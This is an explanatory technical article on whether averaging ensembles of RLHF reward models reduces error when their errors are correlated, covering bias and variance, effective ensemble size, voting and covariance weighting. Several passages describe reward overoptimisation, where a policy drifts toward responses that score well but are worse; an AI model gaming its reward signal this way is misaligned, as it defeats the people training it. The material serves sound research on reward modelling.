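# Does averaging an ensemble of reward models reduce error when their errors are correlated?

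## Reward models and what counts as their error

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because people can read and judge only a small share of the responses produced in training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

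One way to reduce a reward model's error is to train several models, called the members of an ensemble, and average their scores to get the ensemble mean. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they trained simulated robots and Atari players from human judgements of short video clips. A common rule of thumb is that averaging K members cuts error by a factor of the square root of K. This is true if their errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, but members usually learn from the same human judgements and often start from the same pretrained network, so they may err together. How much averaging helps in that case, and whether training the members to differ restores the lost benefit, depend on what "error" means, and the literature uses the word in several ways.

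### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score either one, so preference data consists of pairs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the longer one. The record contains the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, but no numerical score.

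The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns wins into numbers. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

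Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the preference data, which is logistic regression on score differences. For one pair, this loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The preference labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

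### Two ways of using the score

The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy. Best-of-n does not change its weights. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, so only the order of the responses matters. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example of four responses with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect scorer returns the first, while a scorer that gives all four the same score makes the choice random, for an expected quality of about 0.74.

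Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left unchecked, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from where they started. A large λ keeps the policy close to its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(x, y)/λ). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this formula to show how much the size of a score gap matters. If two responses would beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, a person would hardly tell them apart, but training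 on raw scores with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by about ten.

Best-of-n also moves the output away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues tried. Researchers therefore often plot both best-of-n and reinforcement learning against KL. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n, and they warned against comparing the two this way.

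### Putting the members on one scale

Adding 5 to both scores in a pair doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probability. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so r(x, y) + C(x) fits the preference data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function C. A score of 3.1 on its own therefore carries no information about how good a response is.

The offset C(x) is harmless with a single reward model. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so C(x) drops out. In reinforcement learning, it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The ensemble mean is also unaffected, because the average of K constants is a constant. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and median of several scores are meaningless if each member has its own C(x). The minimum might come from the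 same member every time just because its zero point is lowest.

Differences in spread harm the mean. If one member's scores range over ten units and the other four members' scores range over one, the average mostly reflects the first member's scores. Trained models differ in how large their score gaps are, although in theory the Bradley-Terry formula determines the spread by giving a gap of 1 a definite meaning.

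The remedies vary. Christiano and colleagues normalise each member separately and then average. Gao and colleagues shift each model so that the starting policy's average score is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member towards the same zero point. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each member's mean over the candidates for a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. When the candidates are all about equally good, that standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies noise.

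### Error, and three ways to measure it

Target quality is the score a response ought to get. A reward model's error is its score minus target quality, once the scores are on a common scale. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each ensemble member's score into target quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that varies from response to response. The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so only the varying error can change which response scores highest.

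Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if judges only ever compare responses, it is unclear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. They prefer to measure how often a response wins. If they are right, "averaging halves the error" has no literal meaning for open-ended writing. The objection is weaker where researchers supply the number themselves, either from answers they can check or from a gold reward model, a larger network that stands in for the human judge. And if the Bradley-Terry model holds, target quality can be defined as the log-odds that a judge prefers the response to some fixed alternative, which one could in principle measure.

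Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Root-mean-square error is its square root, in the same units as the scores. Confusing the two makes averaging look better or worse than it is, because a fourfold drop in mean squared error is only a twofold drop in root-mean-square error. The square-root-of-K rule applies to root-mean-square error.

Accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, depends only on the order of the scores, while mean squared error also depends on their size. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not the accuracy or the response that best-of-n returns. Sriraman and Block note that a model can rank every pair correctly and have a squared error of any size. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, concludes that a reward model need only preserve the true ranking. That is enough for best-of-n, but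 not always for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

### Bias and variance

Suppose someone trains a reward model many times, using a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices) for each run. Three of the resulting models give scores of 8, 9 and 10 to a response whose target quality is 7. Bias is the average score minus the target quality, here 9 − 7 = 2. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their average, here 2/3. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, here 4 + 2/3, or about 4.7.

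Averaging the three scores gives 9, which removes the scatter but leaves the full bias of 2. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes the mean as "inherently a lower-variance estimation of the reward". "Inherently" is too strong, because averaging does not reduce variance when the members always make the same error. Lowering the variance also does not reduce bias.

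Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what changes between training runs. Suppose long answers happened to win unusually often in one batch of preference data, and a reward model trained on that batch learned to favor length. This error is a bias if every run uses the same batch, but part of the variance if each run uses a fresh one.

### Correlated scores, uncorrelated errors

Two reward models that both overrate long answers will have errors that rise and fall together over a mixed set of responses. The correlation between those errors is the error correlation, ρ. It is easy to confuse with the correlation between the scores, which is much easier to compute. In this invented example, two models score four responses to one prompt:

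| Response | Target quality | A's score | B's score | A's error | B's error | Mean score | Error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | +1 | +1 | 11 | +1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −1 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.93, but their errors have a correlation of exactly zero, because the errors have the same sign on two responses and opposite signs on the other two. Averaging therefore cuts mean squared error from 1 to 0.5 and root-mean-square error from 1 to 0.71, even though the score correlation alone would suggest that the models are near-duplicates and that averaging them is pointless. Accuracy does not change, because A, B and their mean all rank the six pairs correctly.

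If B were a copy of A, the score correlation would rise only from 0.93 to 1, but averaging would no longer reduce error at all.

The reason is that both models track quality. Let V be the variance of target quality over the responses and s² the variance of each model's error. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the score correlation is

(V + ρs²)/(V + s²).

In the table V is 11.25 and s² is 1, so moving ρ all the way from 0 to 1 only takes this expression from 0.92 to 1. (The table's own figure is a shade above 0.92 because B's errors happen to lean towards the better responses.)

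Pooling many prompts makes the problem worse because V then includes differences between prompts. Landesberg measured a similar effect with GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the pooled data and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference labels, and these differences don't help to choose between two responses to the same prompt.

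Afrin and Shihab prove that the error correlation ρ cannot be determined from the members' scores alone without further assumptions. If a bias shared by all members, such as one toward longer responses, is counted as part of the target quality instead of as error, every score stays the same. Agreement between members may therefore reflect either quality or a shared mistake. Disagreement, the spread of the members' scores around their mean, cannot distinguish the two, because a shared error does not change it. Measuring ρ requires an outside standard of quality, and if that standard is imperfect, its noise enters every member's measured error and looks just like shared error.

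### Error on the responses that win

All the figures above describe a fixed set of responses. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour responses for their high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, where the score is target quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed. If quality has variance V and noise has variance s², a response's expected quality is above average by V/(V + s²) times the amount its score is above average. When V and s² are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, so its score overrates it by an expected 1 point. Across all responses, the errors still average zero.

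Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the policy begins to write responses unlike those in the preference data. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs does little to predict how it will score these responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet any two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Enough optimisation can also lower target quality while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation. Independent normal noise cannot cause this, because in Gao and colleagues' formula expected quality always rises with the score.

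The effect of averaging on error therefore has to be measured both on a fixed set of responses and on the responses the ensemble selects. An ensemble can have a much lower root-mean-square error than its members on a test set and still overrate its top choice by nearly as much as a single model would, if every member overrates the responses that score highest.

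## The square-root-of-K result and what correlation does to it

The claim that averaging K reward models cuts error by a factor of √K assumes that each model's errors average zero over the responses in question, that all the models have the same error variance, σ², and that no two models' errors are correlated. It also assumes that whoever picked the responses didn't look at the scores, so the selection doesn't favour responses that the models overrate.

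The derivation is short. Write e₁, …, e_K for the members' errors on one response. The error of the ensemble mean is ē = (e₁ + … + e_K)/K, and squaring it gives

ē² = (1/K²) × (K squares such as e₁², plus K(K − 1) cross terms such as e₁e₂).

Each squared term averages σ² over the responses, and each cross term averages zero because the errors are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The mean squared error is therefore Kσ²/K² = σ²/K, and the root-mean-square error is σ/√K. An ensemble of four has half the root-mean-square error of a single model, and an ensemble of sixteen has a quarter.

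With five members, the sum has 5 squares and 20 cross terms, so assuming uncorrelated errors removes 20 of the 25 terms. The equal-variance assumption matters much less. In *When Networks Disagree*, Perrone and Cooper (1992) derived the result for neural networks in general by comparing the ensemble's mean squared error with the average for its members. By that comparison, averaging uncorrelated errors reduces mean squared error by a factor of exactly K, however much the members differ in accuracy. They wrote that a larger population of networks could "in principle make the estimation error arbitrarily small", but immediately warned that the assumptions eventually break down as the population grows.

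They also gave a case where the result fails. Suppose someone wants to estimate a bell curve from N data points. One way is to centre a curve on the mean of all the points. Another is to average N curves, each centred on the mean of the data with a different point left out. The average of the N curves does worse than the single curve, though averaging would be a large improvement if the N curves had independent errors. Their errors are nearly the same because any two of the curves share all but two of the N data points, and the errors are also not zero on average.

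### How the claim appears in work on reward models

Researchers who study reward models and AI judges (language models prompted to grade answers) usually state the result as a fall in variance, but they don't always state their assumptions. The boldest wording is in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), where one judge rates the same answer k times and "per-call variance drops as 1/k". This is right for the random part of the ratings, because each call is sampled independently. But all k calls go to the same model, so averaging doesn't remove errors the model makes every time. The paper calls the gain "noise control, not new judgment". Its evidence is a fall in tied ratings, from 20.4% to 4.5% as k went from 1 to 8. An average of eight ratings can take many more values than a single rating, so ties would become rarer even if the average were no closer to the truth.

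*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) is more careful. Its score is the average of K yes-or-no judgements, one for each item on a checklist, and its formula for the variance of that score includes every covariance between judgements. Each judgement has a variance of at most 1/4, and the paper derives a bound of 1/(4K) for the average only by also assuming that the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a square-root rate for policies trained against an ensemble whose members are unbiased.

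Papers state how much averaging reduces error more often than they measure it. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) averaged the scores that a single reward model gives under several wordings of its instructions. Going from one wording to six cut the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.2, where independence would predict 0.73. Xue also averaged over random dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's scoring layer on each pass. Twelve passes cut the standard deviation from 1.9 to 1.0, where independence would predict 0.55. Both reductions are well short of a factor of √K. The numbers are hard to interpret further because Xue describes the quantity in one place as the spread of accuracy and in another as the spread of predicted rewards, and neither is error against target quality.

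### Correlated errors

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, call independent errors an "idealized (and not realistic)" setting. Dropping the premise changes one step of the derivation. Each cross term now averages ρσ² instead of zero, where ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of members. There are K(K − 1) cross terms, so

Var(ē) = σ²(1/K + ((K − 1)/K)ρ).

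The same expression can be rearranged as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K. If ρ is positive, one can think of each member's error as a shared error with variance ρσ² plus a member-specific error with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the member-specific variance by K but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the total never falls below ρσ², however many members are added. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give the formula for a pool of regression models and note that averaging reduces the variance to σ²/K when ρ is 0 and does not reduce it when ρ is 1.

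For five reward models with ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean error is σ²(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6σ², so the root-mean-square error is 0.77σ. It would be 0.45σ if the errors were uncorrelated. Averaging infinitely many models with ρ = 0.5 would lower it to 0.71σ, so five models achieve more than three quarters of the reduction in root-mean-square error that averaging can provide.

The effective number of models is the number of uncorrelated models whose average would have the same error variance as the ensemble's average. For K models with equal error variances and pairwise error correlation ρ, it is K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which for five models at ρ = 0.5 is 5/3, or about 1.67. As K grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so it never exceeds two when ρ = 0.5. For models with unequal variances, Afrin and Shihab define it as the models' average error variance divided by the variance of the mean's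 error, which gives the same number when the variances are equal.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean as a multiple of σ, the error of one member:

| ρ | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 100 | No limit on K | Effective number at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 3.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.27 |
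| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the benefit of a large ensemble. At ρ = 0.1, averaging a hundred models cuts root-mean-square error by a factor of three, compared with ten if the errors were independent. Shared error becomes the larger part of the remaining error once K exceeds (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is nine models at ρ = 0.1 and one at ρ = 0.5. If ρ is above 0.25, no ensemble, however large, can halve the root-mean-square error.

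The table also shows why it helps to make members differ. Five models at ρ = 0.3 have an error of 0.66σ, which is lower than any number of models can reach at ρ = 0.5. This assumes that lowering the correlation does not change each member's own error.

Negative correlation would reduce the error more than independence does. Averaging five models with ρ = −0.1 would give an error of 0.35σ and an effective number of 8.3. The lowest possible correlation is −1/(K − 1), because anything lower would make the variance of the mean negative, and at that value the errors cancel completely. For two models the limit is −1, where the errors are always equal and opposite. For a hundred models it is about −0.01, so the correlation in a large ensemble can be only slightly negative.

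Independent training on shared data does not produce negative correlation, at least on average. Maulana and Lee (2021), in *Ensemble and Auxiliary Tasks for Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse members that learn from one dataset and differ only in their random numbers. The covariance between two such members' scores for a given input equals the variance that comes from the draw of the dataset, which cannot be negative. Negative correlation would require training in which one member's errors influence another's.

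### Shared bias

The derivation also assumed that errors average zero. If they don't, the mean squared error at a given response has an extra term. In Maulana and Lee's decomposition it is

(average bias)² + (average variance)/K + (1 − 1/K) × (average covariance),

plus any noise in the target itself. Nothing divides the bias by K. Biases can cancel if some members overrate a response and others underrate it. But members that come out of the same training procedure all have the same expected error, and then, as *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes, the bias of the ensemble is exactly the bias of one member.

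The same error can appear as either bias or correlation, so it is easy to count twice. Suppose half the responses are long, and every member overrates long responses by 1 and underrates short ones by 1. Each member also adds independent noise with a variance of 1. For a single long response, the errors across many training runs have a bias of 1, a variance of 1 and no correlation between members. The mean of five members then has a mean squared error of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. Across all the responses, the errors average zero, with a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between members. The correlated formula gives the same mean squared error, 2 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.2.

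So the errors of one ensemble's members can be independent in one sense and correlated at 0.5 in another, depending on what varies. The second sense is the useful one for choosing between responses, and it is what ρ means here.

### A guarantee that survives correlation

None of this means that averaging correlated models is harmful. In 1995 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published an identity that needs none of the four premises. Take one response with target quality q, let s₁, …, s_K be the members' scores and let m be their mean. Then

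(m − q)² = average of (sᵢ − q)² − average of (sᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the mean is the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. This follows from writing sᵢ − q as (sᵢ − m) + (m − q), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross term, 2(sᵢ − m)(m − q), averages to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

In the earlier example, with scores of 8, 9 and 10 and a target quality of 7, the members' average squared error is 4.67 and their disagreement is 0.67. The difference is 4, the squared error of the mean.

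Disagreement is an average of squares, so it is never negative. The ensemble mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the average of the members' squared errors, whatever the correlation or bias, and it is strictly smaller on any response where the members disagree. The ensemble can still be worse than its best member, as in the example, where the model that scored 8 has a squared error of only 1. Someone who knew in advance which model that was would do better to use it alone.

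Afrin and Shihab show that members with equal variances and a common offset have an expected disagreement of σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. Subtracting this from σ², as the identity requires, gives the correlated-variance formula, σ²(1/K + ((K − 1)/K)ρ). Correlation reduces the benefit of averaging because it reduces disagreement.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded "We want the networks to disagree!", provided the members' own errors do not rise. They tested this on five small networks learning a square wave from 200 examples. When a different 40 examples were left out of each network's training, the ensemble's error was about the same as when every network trained on all 200. Training on less data had made the members differ more, but it had also made them less accurate. They reported that in other set-ups the ensemble's error could rise or fall.

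The identity holds for each response separately, including the one the ensemble picks in best-of-n sampling. But it compares the ensemble with its members on that same response, and a single reward model would often have picked a different one.

### Voting and ranking lack the guarantee

Some developers let several models vote on which of two responses is better, instead of averaging scores. If the models' errors are independent, this works very well: eleven models that are each wrong 30% of the time give a majority that is wrong 8% of the time. Without independence, a vote can be worse than the average voter. Here is an invented case with three models and five pairs of responses:

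| Pair | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |

Each model is right on 60% of the pairs, but the majority vote is right on only 40%. If the models were independent and had the same accuracy, the majority would be right on 65%. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.17, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.25 models, so someone relying on the effective number would expect the vote to help.

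The loss comes from rounding. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average verdict on pair 1 is 1/3. Over the five pairs, the average verdict has a mean squared error of 0.27, against 0.40 for the members, as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity requires. Rounding 1/3 down to "wrong" removes that gain and leaves the majority with more error than the average member. Majority voting has a weaker guarantee. As Hauptvogel and Igel note, its error rate is at most twice the average member's, because at least half the members must be wrong whenever the majority is wrong.

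Averaging scores can reduce squared error without improving the ranking. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 point, and three reward models estimate the gap as +1, +1 and −4. Two of the three rank the pair correctly. Their mean estimate is −0.67, which ranks it wrongly, although its squared error is 2.8 and the three models' average squared error is 8.3. Under best-of-n, an ensemble can therefore have a lower squared error than its members have on average and still return a worse response.

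*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help. The vote did worse than the best model, but that is a hard standard because one has to know which model is best. That comparison doesn't show whether the vote beat the average model.

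### Dependent sources before neural networks

The formula is much older than reward models. Survey researchers encountered the problem when they interviewed people in clusters, since neighbours tend to resemble each other. In the textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965), Leslie Kish called the resulting increase in variance the design effect. With m interviews per cluster and a correlation of ρ within clusters, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 interviews per village and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 1,000 interviews provide about as much information as 513 from people chosen at random. Afrin and Shihab point out that the effective number of reward models comes from applying Kish's formula to scores.

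Forecasters wanted to know how to weight several forecasts of the same quantity. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) derived the best weights for two unbiased forecasts from the variances of their errors and the correlation between them, and tried combinations on forecasts of airline passenger numbers.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* how correlation limits the value of consulting more experts. If K experts have normally distributed errors with equal variances and a common correlation ρ, their combined opinion is worth as much as that of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent experts, and never more than 1/ρ. A decision-maker who pays for each opinion should therefore stop after a few. The same reasoning applies to ensembles of reward models, because each extra member requires another training run and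 another pass over each response.

### Weights based on covariance

If correlation limits the plain average, perhaps a weighted average can do better. For two members A and B, Bates and Granger's weight on A is

(σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B)/(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B),

and B gets the remainder. Suppose A has an error variance of 1 and B a variance of 4:

| ρ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance with these weights | Variance with equal weights |
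|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

Equal weights do worse than A alone in every row. The best weights never do worse than A, and they give B zero weight at ρ = 0.5 and a negative weight at ρ = 0.8. In the negative case, B makes the same mistakes as A on a larger scale, so subtracting a little of B's score removes some of A's error. This is sound on a fixed set of responses, but it looks risky as a training signal because a policy could raise its score by writing responses that B rates badly.

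Perrone and Cooper show that, for any number of members, the best weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of the members' error variances and covariances. If the members are uncorrelated, each one's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. If all the members have the same variance and all pairs have the same correlation, the best weights are equal, so weighting does not lower the floor of ρσ². Unequal weights help when the members differ in accuracy or when some are near-copies of others.

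The second case is plausible for reward models. For example, four models might have errors that correlate at 0.95 with one another, while a fifth has errors that correlate with none of theirs. A plain average gives the four correlated models 80% of the weight and has a root-mean-square error of 0.81σ. The best weights give the fifth model 49% and each of the others about 13%, which reduces the error to 0.70σ. That is close to the error of two independent models, because the four correlated models are nearly equivalent to one.

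Someone has to estimate the covariances first. Five members have 15 distinct variances and covariances, and 25 members have 325. Krogh and Vedelsby found a way to need fewer labels. Target quality cancels out of the difference between two members' scores, so the average squared difference equals the sum of the two mean squared errors minus twice the average product of the errors. Labelled responses are therefore needed only to estimate each member's own error, and unlabelled responses supply the rest. For two members with zero-mean errors and the same variance, this becomes

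ρ = 1 − (average squared difference between their scores)/(2σ²).

Noise in the labels does not change the best weights, though it distorts the estimate of ρ. Afrin and Shihab show that independent label noise adds the same constant to every entry of the covariance matrix. When the weights sum to one, this adds the same constant to the variance of every weighting, so the weighting with the lowest variance stays the same.

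Near-copies are more of a problem because they make the matrix almost impossible to invert, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the weights. Perrone and Cooper advise dropping them first. In their experiment, which combined ten networks at a time to recognize handwritten characters, they computed the weights as if the errors were uncorrelated. The ensemble matched or beat the best single network every time, so weights that ignore correlation can be good enough.

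Hauptvogel and Igel accounted for correlation when weighting ensembles of image and text classifiers. They chose the weights that minimised a bound on the vote's error. The bound depends on how often each pair of members is wrong on the same example, which must be estimated from held-out data. Across four datasets, the weights could improve accuracy. They were especially useful when the ensemble included several snapshots from the same training run, because they limited the harm from weak or redundant snapshots. But weighting can't remove a bias that all the members share.

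### What correlation does to accuracy

The results so far concern squared error, but developers often report accuracy. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) work out a case in which accuracy follows from squared error. Each question has two possible answers, and each model outputs its log-odds for the correct one, which are positive when it favours that answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. Across questions, each model's log-odds are normally distributed with mean 1 and variance σ², and any two models' log-odds have correlation ρ.

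The best weights are equal here, because the models are interchangeable. If one adds up the models' log-odds and picks the favoured answer, accuracy is

Φ(√(K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ))/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The quantity under the square root is the effective number of models. With σ = 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Five uncorrelated models are right 87% of the time, 25 are right 99% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as more join. At ρ = 0.5, five models reach 74%, and accuracy levels off at 76% no matter how many models one adds.

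On the other 24% of questions, the shared part of the log-odds favours the wrong answer, so adding models makes the ensemble more consistently wrong. Extra models never lower overall accuracy in this example. The normal distribution and the interchangeable models rule out patterns like the five pairs above, where three models that were each right 60% of the time produced a majority that was right 40% of the time.

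## Why models trained on the same preferences err together

The correlated-variance formula takes the error correlation ρ as given and does not explain where it comes from. If a developer made a reward model many times, each time collecting N fresh comparisons from the same pool of prompts and annotators and training with a new seed, the score of any one response would vary, partly because of the comparisons and partly because of the seed. The members of an ensemble usually differ only in the seed, so they share any error that comes from the comparisons.

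### Data variance and seed variance

Fix one response. Let D be a dataset of N comparisons, let m(D) be the response's average score over all seeds when every run trains on D, and let μ be the average of m(D) over all datasets. The variance of the score splits exactly into two parts:

- V_data, the average of (m(D) − μ)² over datasets
- V_seed, the average of (score − m(D))² over datasets and seeds

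Now take two members with the same D and different seeds. Once D is fixed, their scores are independent, so the product of their deviations from μ averages (m(D) − μ)². Averaging again over datasets gives V_data, which is therefore the covariance between the two members. Dividing by the total variance gives

ρ = V_data/(V_data + V_seed).

*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) shows that, for any learning method that uses random numbers, the correlation between two members' scores is V_data/(V_data + V_seed). V_data is the variance due to the training data, which all members share, and V_seed is the variance due to each member's random seed. The members' errors have the same correlation as their scores because the target quality of a single response is constant. The mean of K members has variance V_data + V_seed/K.

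Suppose the squared bias is 0.2, the data variance 0.5 and the seed variance 0.3. One model has a mean squared error of 1.0, and ρ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Averaging five members lowers the mean squared error to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.76. Root-mean-square error falls from 1 to 0.87, a drop of 13%, compared with 55% under the square-root-of-K rule. Even with infinitely many members, the drop would be only 16%.

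These numbers are invented, and few measurements of the split exist. For five networks that predicted scores in Atari games, Maulana and Lee estimated an average variance of 1.09 and an average covariance of 0.99. This puts ρ at about 0.91, so the five networks were equivalent to about 1.08 independent ones. However, each network trained towards a target computed from the ensemble's average, which may have made their predictions more alike.

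Changing the random seed changes a reward model's scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten separate scoring layers on one frozen language model and trained them all on the same preferences. On prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14.

That spread probably overstates how much the ten layers differ in their choices. Each layer has only 2,048 weights, so training it amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem. Maulana and Lee note that convex training reaches the same minimum from any seed. The differences must then come from runs that stopped early, or from directions that the preference data do not determine, such as each prompt's arbitrary offset, which does not affect the layers' choices.

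### Independent runs around a wrong centre

Reward models trained on the same dataset D with different seeds are independent given D, but their predictions scatter around the mean across seeds, m(D), which is itself wrong. They therefore share the error in m(D).

Suppose a response has a target quality of 7, but the comparisons happened to favour answers like it, so m(D) is 7.8. Five runs might give 7.3, 8.1, 7.9, 7.6 and 8.3, which average 7.84. A thousand runs would average very close to 7.8. The square-root-of-K rule correctly describes how fast the average approaches 7.8, but adding runs does not reduce the difference of 0.8 between m(D) and the target.

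As with the overrated long responses earlier, the remaining 0.8 can count as a shared bias or as a correlated error. Here is the worked example under three conventions:

| What varies | Squared bias | Variance | ρ | Mean squared error of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, with one dataset | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Datasets and seeds, for one response | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Responses, for one trained ensemble | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

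The last row assumes that the errors average to zero across responses. In that row, bias and data variance both contribute to ρ because they make the ensemble members wrong in the same direction on the same response.

The correlation of zero in the first row is correct when computed over seeds, but it is a mistake to combine it with the squared bias of 0.2 from the second row. That would give 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, less than half the true error.

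*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a guarantee for ensembles that assumes the reward models' errors are unbiased. The paper attributes a reward model's error to annotation noise and the randomness of training, and notes that overoptimisation persists when the models share errors. Models trained on the same labels share the annotation noise, so averaging them reduces only the error from the randomness of training.

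### Where the shared error comes from

The most obvious source of shared error is the sample of comparisons. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons might contain 40 about tax law, and the shorter answer might have won 27 of those by chance. Every model in the ensemble would then learn to favour short answers about tax. More comparisons fix this, because chance imbalances average out in a larger sample.

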